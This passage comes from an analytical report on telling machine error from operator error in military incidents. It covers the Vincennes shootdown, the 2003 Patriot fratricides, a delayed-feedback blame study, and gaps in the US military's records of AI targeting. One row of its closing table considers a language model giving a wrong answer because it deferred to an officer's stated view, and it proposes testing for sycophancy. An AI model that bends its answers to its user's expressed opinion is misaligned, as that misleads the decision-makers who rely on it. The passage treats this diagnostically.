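Asking the crew what went wrong is the natural way to fill these gaps, but Parakh and Feigh (2026) give one reason for caution in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*. They recruited 30 video game players to command a simulated carrier group and analyzed the results of 26. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, each player divided five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send on defense, and another did the same for offense.

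The timing of the defense mattered most. The defense adviser tended to recommend sending aircraft immediately and in a group, but players scored higher in games where they sent them late and a few at a time. The timing of the attack had a smaller effect, but after a bad game, players who kept the same defensive strategy often switched from attacking early, as the offense adviser recommended, to attacking late. They did this much less often after a good game (p = 0.002 for the difference in pattern). Some players changed their defense after losing, but often not to the approach that worked better.

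The study is small, and its regressions have no term for differences between players, although each played six games. Parakh and Feigh also inferred blame from what players changed, but a player who delayed the attack may have wanted to keep aircraft in reserve without thinking that the offense adviser had been wrong. The experiment cannot show that delayed feedback caused the mistake, because no group got immediate feedback for comparison and players could see a running score during the game.

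It is still decent evidence that people who have just lost can change a decision that did not cause the loss. An officer who does that may well name the wrong cause in a debrief, especially if several systems gave advice and the result came hours later. In a related finding, Glickman and Sharot's participants underestimated how much a biased algorithm had influenced them.

Debriefs are more useful for facts that only the officer can supply, such as which screen they were looking at or what they expected to see. The evaluator should interview crew members separately, if possible before they learn the outcome, and compare their accounts with the logs. Conflicts between a debrief and the logs can be informative, as in the best-known case of a crew misreading a largely automated system.

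### The Vincennes, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis combat system tracks aircraft by radar and can guide missiles to them. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, later analysis found that Aegis had worked correctly and had shown a civilian aircraft climbing after takeoff, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft.

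Comparing those two accounts let investigators separate machine error from crew error. In the Navy's formal investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, they had data tapes from the ship's system. Without the tapes, they would have relied on sailors who sincerely remembered a descending aircraft, and a faulty radar would have been a plausible explanation. They concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role.

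The crew had reasons to expect an attack before anyone looked at the track. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit the USS Stark a year earlier. This fits the idea that they interpreted the data to match their expectations. Replaying the exchange would add little, because the radar's altitude reading did not depend on what the crew believed. The crew also had little time, since by the Pentagon's account the captain decided to fire less than four minutes after he first learned of a possible threat. That was probably long enough for someone to read an altitude twice, but the crew was also in a surface battle.

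The tapes show what the system recorded but not what each sailor noticed, so they cannot establish whether the crew rejected the system's output or never took it in. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin describe the crew as having rejected it, which would be algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues write more cautiously in their study of automation bias that the crew did not seem to recognize the information. If the sailors never noticed the altitude trend, they needed a better display, and the Pentagon's review did suggest looking at ways to show on the main screens whether a contact was climbing or descending. If they saw the trend and disbelieved it, they needed training on when to trust the system.

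### The Patriot batteries, 2003

During the 2003 Iraq war, US Army Patriot batteries, which defend against missiles and aircraft, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three people. In both cases the system had wrongly classified a friendly aircraft as a missile. Comparing the classification with the actual aircraft is enough to show that the machine made an error, but not to explain why nobody stopped the launch.

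Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, argue that the operators had the ability and the time to examine the tracks, realize they were not missiles, and halt the engagement or destroy the interceptors in flight. They say the operators did not do so because they had been trained to trust the system. The British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado put the time available at about one minute. That is enough time to look at a track, but it may not be enough for a typical crew to identify it correctly. To find out, investigators would need to time other crews with the same display and threat warnings.

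The system's operating mode is also important evidence. In automatic mode, Patriot can fire unless someone intervenes, so a crew that does nothing might trust the system, be inattentive or lack time to respond. In semi-automatic mode, a person has to act before it fires. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the incidents, an operator in semi-automatic mode confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track. Confirmation is much better evidence than inaction that the operator accepted the machine's error, although it does not show whether the display gave the operator good reason to doubt the identification.

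The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and blamed a chain of human and machine failures, including an operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software that it considered poorly suited to the mission. The Army preferred automatic mode because it was faster, and critics faulted its training for emphasizing "rote drills" over judgment. The Army made these choices long before the crews went on duty, so disciplining the operators would have left most of the causes in place.

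Testing before the war had also given little warning. According to Razin and Alexander, it included a few live intercepts of aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated trajectories. Friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties in the war, many with features absent from the tests. Even if 500 simulated trajectories had produced no false classifications, the true rate could still have been as high as about 0.6% (3 ÷ 500), or 120 false classifications in 20,000 sorties. That limit assumes that the simulated aircraft resembled the real ones. Patriot's success against all nine ballistic missiles it engaged in the war was weak evidence about how it would treat friendly aircraft.

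Razin and Alexander add that many factors contributed and that removing any one would have prevented the deaths. If so, each factor accounts for the whole loss, and a verdict of "60% machine, 40% crew" would have no clear meaning.

The systems in both disasters classified tracks using radar data and fixed rules. With a language model, investigators would also need the full exchange to determine whether the operator's own words had produced the answer.

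### Whether the US military can tell

Those records may not exist. Five witnesses discussed military AI at a congressional hearing on September 16, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to the improper targeting of civilians. Joe Chapa, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston, said it is hard to reconstruct an AI recommendation afterward.

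Klasing represents an advocacy group and may not have seen the military's internal records, but the military has said something similar about itself. Airwars (2026), an organization that investigates civilian harm, and The Independent asked about a US strike in Iraq in February 2024 that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior official had said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. But a spokesperson told the investigators that the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific strikes. If that is true, nobody can start to investigate whether the AI's advice was wrong or the operators accepted it too readily.

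The strike on an Iranian elementary school in February 2026 has raised the same question. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that Iranian state media said the strike killed at least 168 children, and that some Democrats in Congress have asked whether AI was partly at fault. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions". This may be true, but it does not answer the question, since a person can base the final decision on a model's mistake. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* relies on unnamed sources, who may be right, but outsiders cannot check their account without the targeting records.

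Such questions may be getting harder to answer. Oliverio also reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found in May that funding for a data platform on civilian harm had ended. Crow and Warren, two Democrats in Congress, and their colleagues wrote to ask Hegseth how the department would correct the deficiencies identified in that evaluation. On September 23, Briseño (2026) reported in *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* that Democratic lawmakers had expressed concern in another letter that the department had put adoption ahead of governance, and that this may have led to faulty AI-assisted operations.

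Investigators would have most of what they need if each full exchange were saved with the model version and a one-line note of the officer's first view. Classified storage and access rules would add some cost, but a service that already logs its radar tracks could probably manage it.

### Findings and remedies

In the table, "supported" means that the pattern of evidence makes a finding more likely than the obvious alternatives. A single incident can rarely show a disposition, so several remedies include a further test.

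| Pattern of evidence | Supported finding | Finding to leave open | Justified remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer was wrong, but it is usually right in a replay without the officer's view | The stated view contributed to the wrong answer | Whether the model gave the view too much weight | Ask without stating a view, and test the model for sycophancy |
| The answer is wrong with or without the view, and similar "almost certain" answers are often wrong | The model is overconfident in cases like this | Whether the officer would have checked a less certain answer | Display the measured accuracy of such answers |
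| The model flagged doubt, and most other officers find the contrary evidence in time | The officer accepted advice that called for a check | Whether this was automation bias or a single lapse | Require a check, and test more officers with prepared advice |
| The advice was wrong, and few officers can check it in time | The procedure relied on an unrealistic check | Whether officers would check if they had time | Speed up the check or restrict the model's use |
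| The system's data were right, but the crew reported the opposite | The error arose between the system's data and the crew's report | Whether the crew missed, misread or rejected the data | Improve the display, and test recognition and trust separately |
| The system's label was wrong, and an operator confirmed it | Both the machine's error and the operator's confirmation contributed | What share of the blame each deserves | Correct the classification rules, and review training and displays |
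| Officer and model became more certain over several messages without new evidence | Certainty rose more than the evidence justified | Whether a feedback loop or the model's confident tone was responsible | Run a trial that blocks one direction of influence |
| Errors are more common when officers consult the model, and nobody rated the cases' difficulty | None about the model's effect | Whether the model helps or harms | Rate the difficulty, and randomize access in the next trial |
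| No record shows what the model said, or whether anyone used it | None about the model's role | Whether the model, the operators or both were at fault | Start keeping the records before changing the model or the training |
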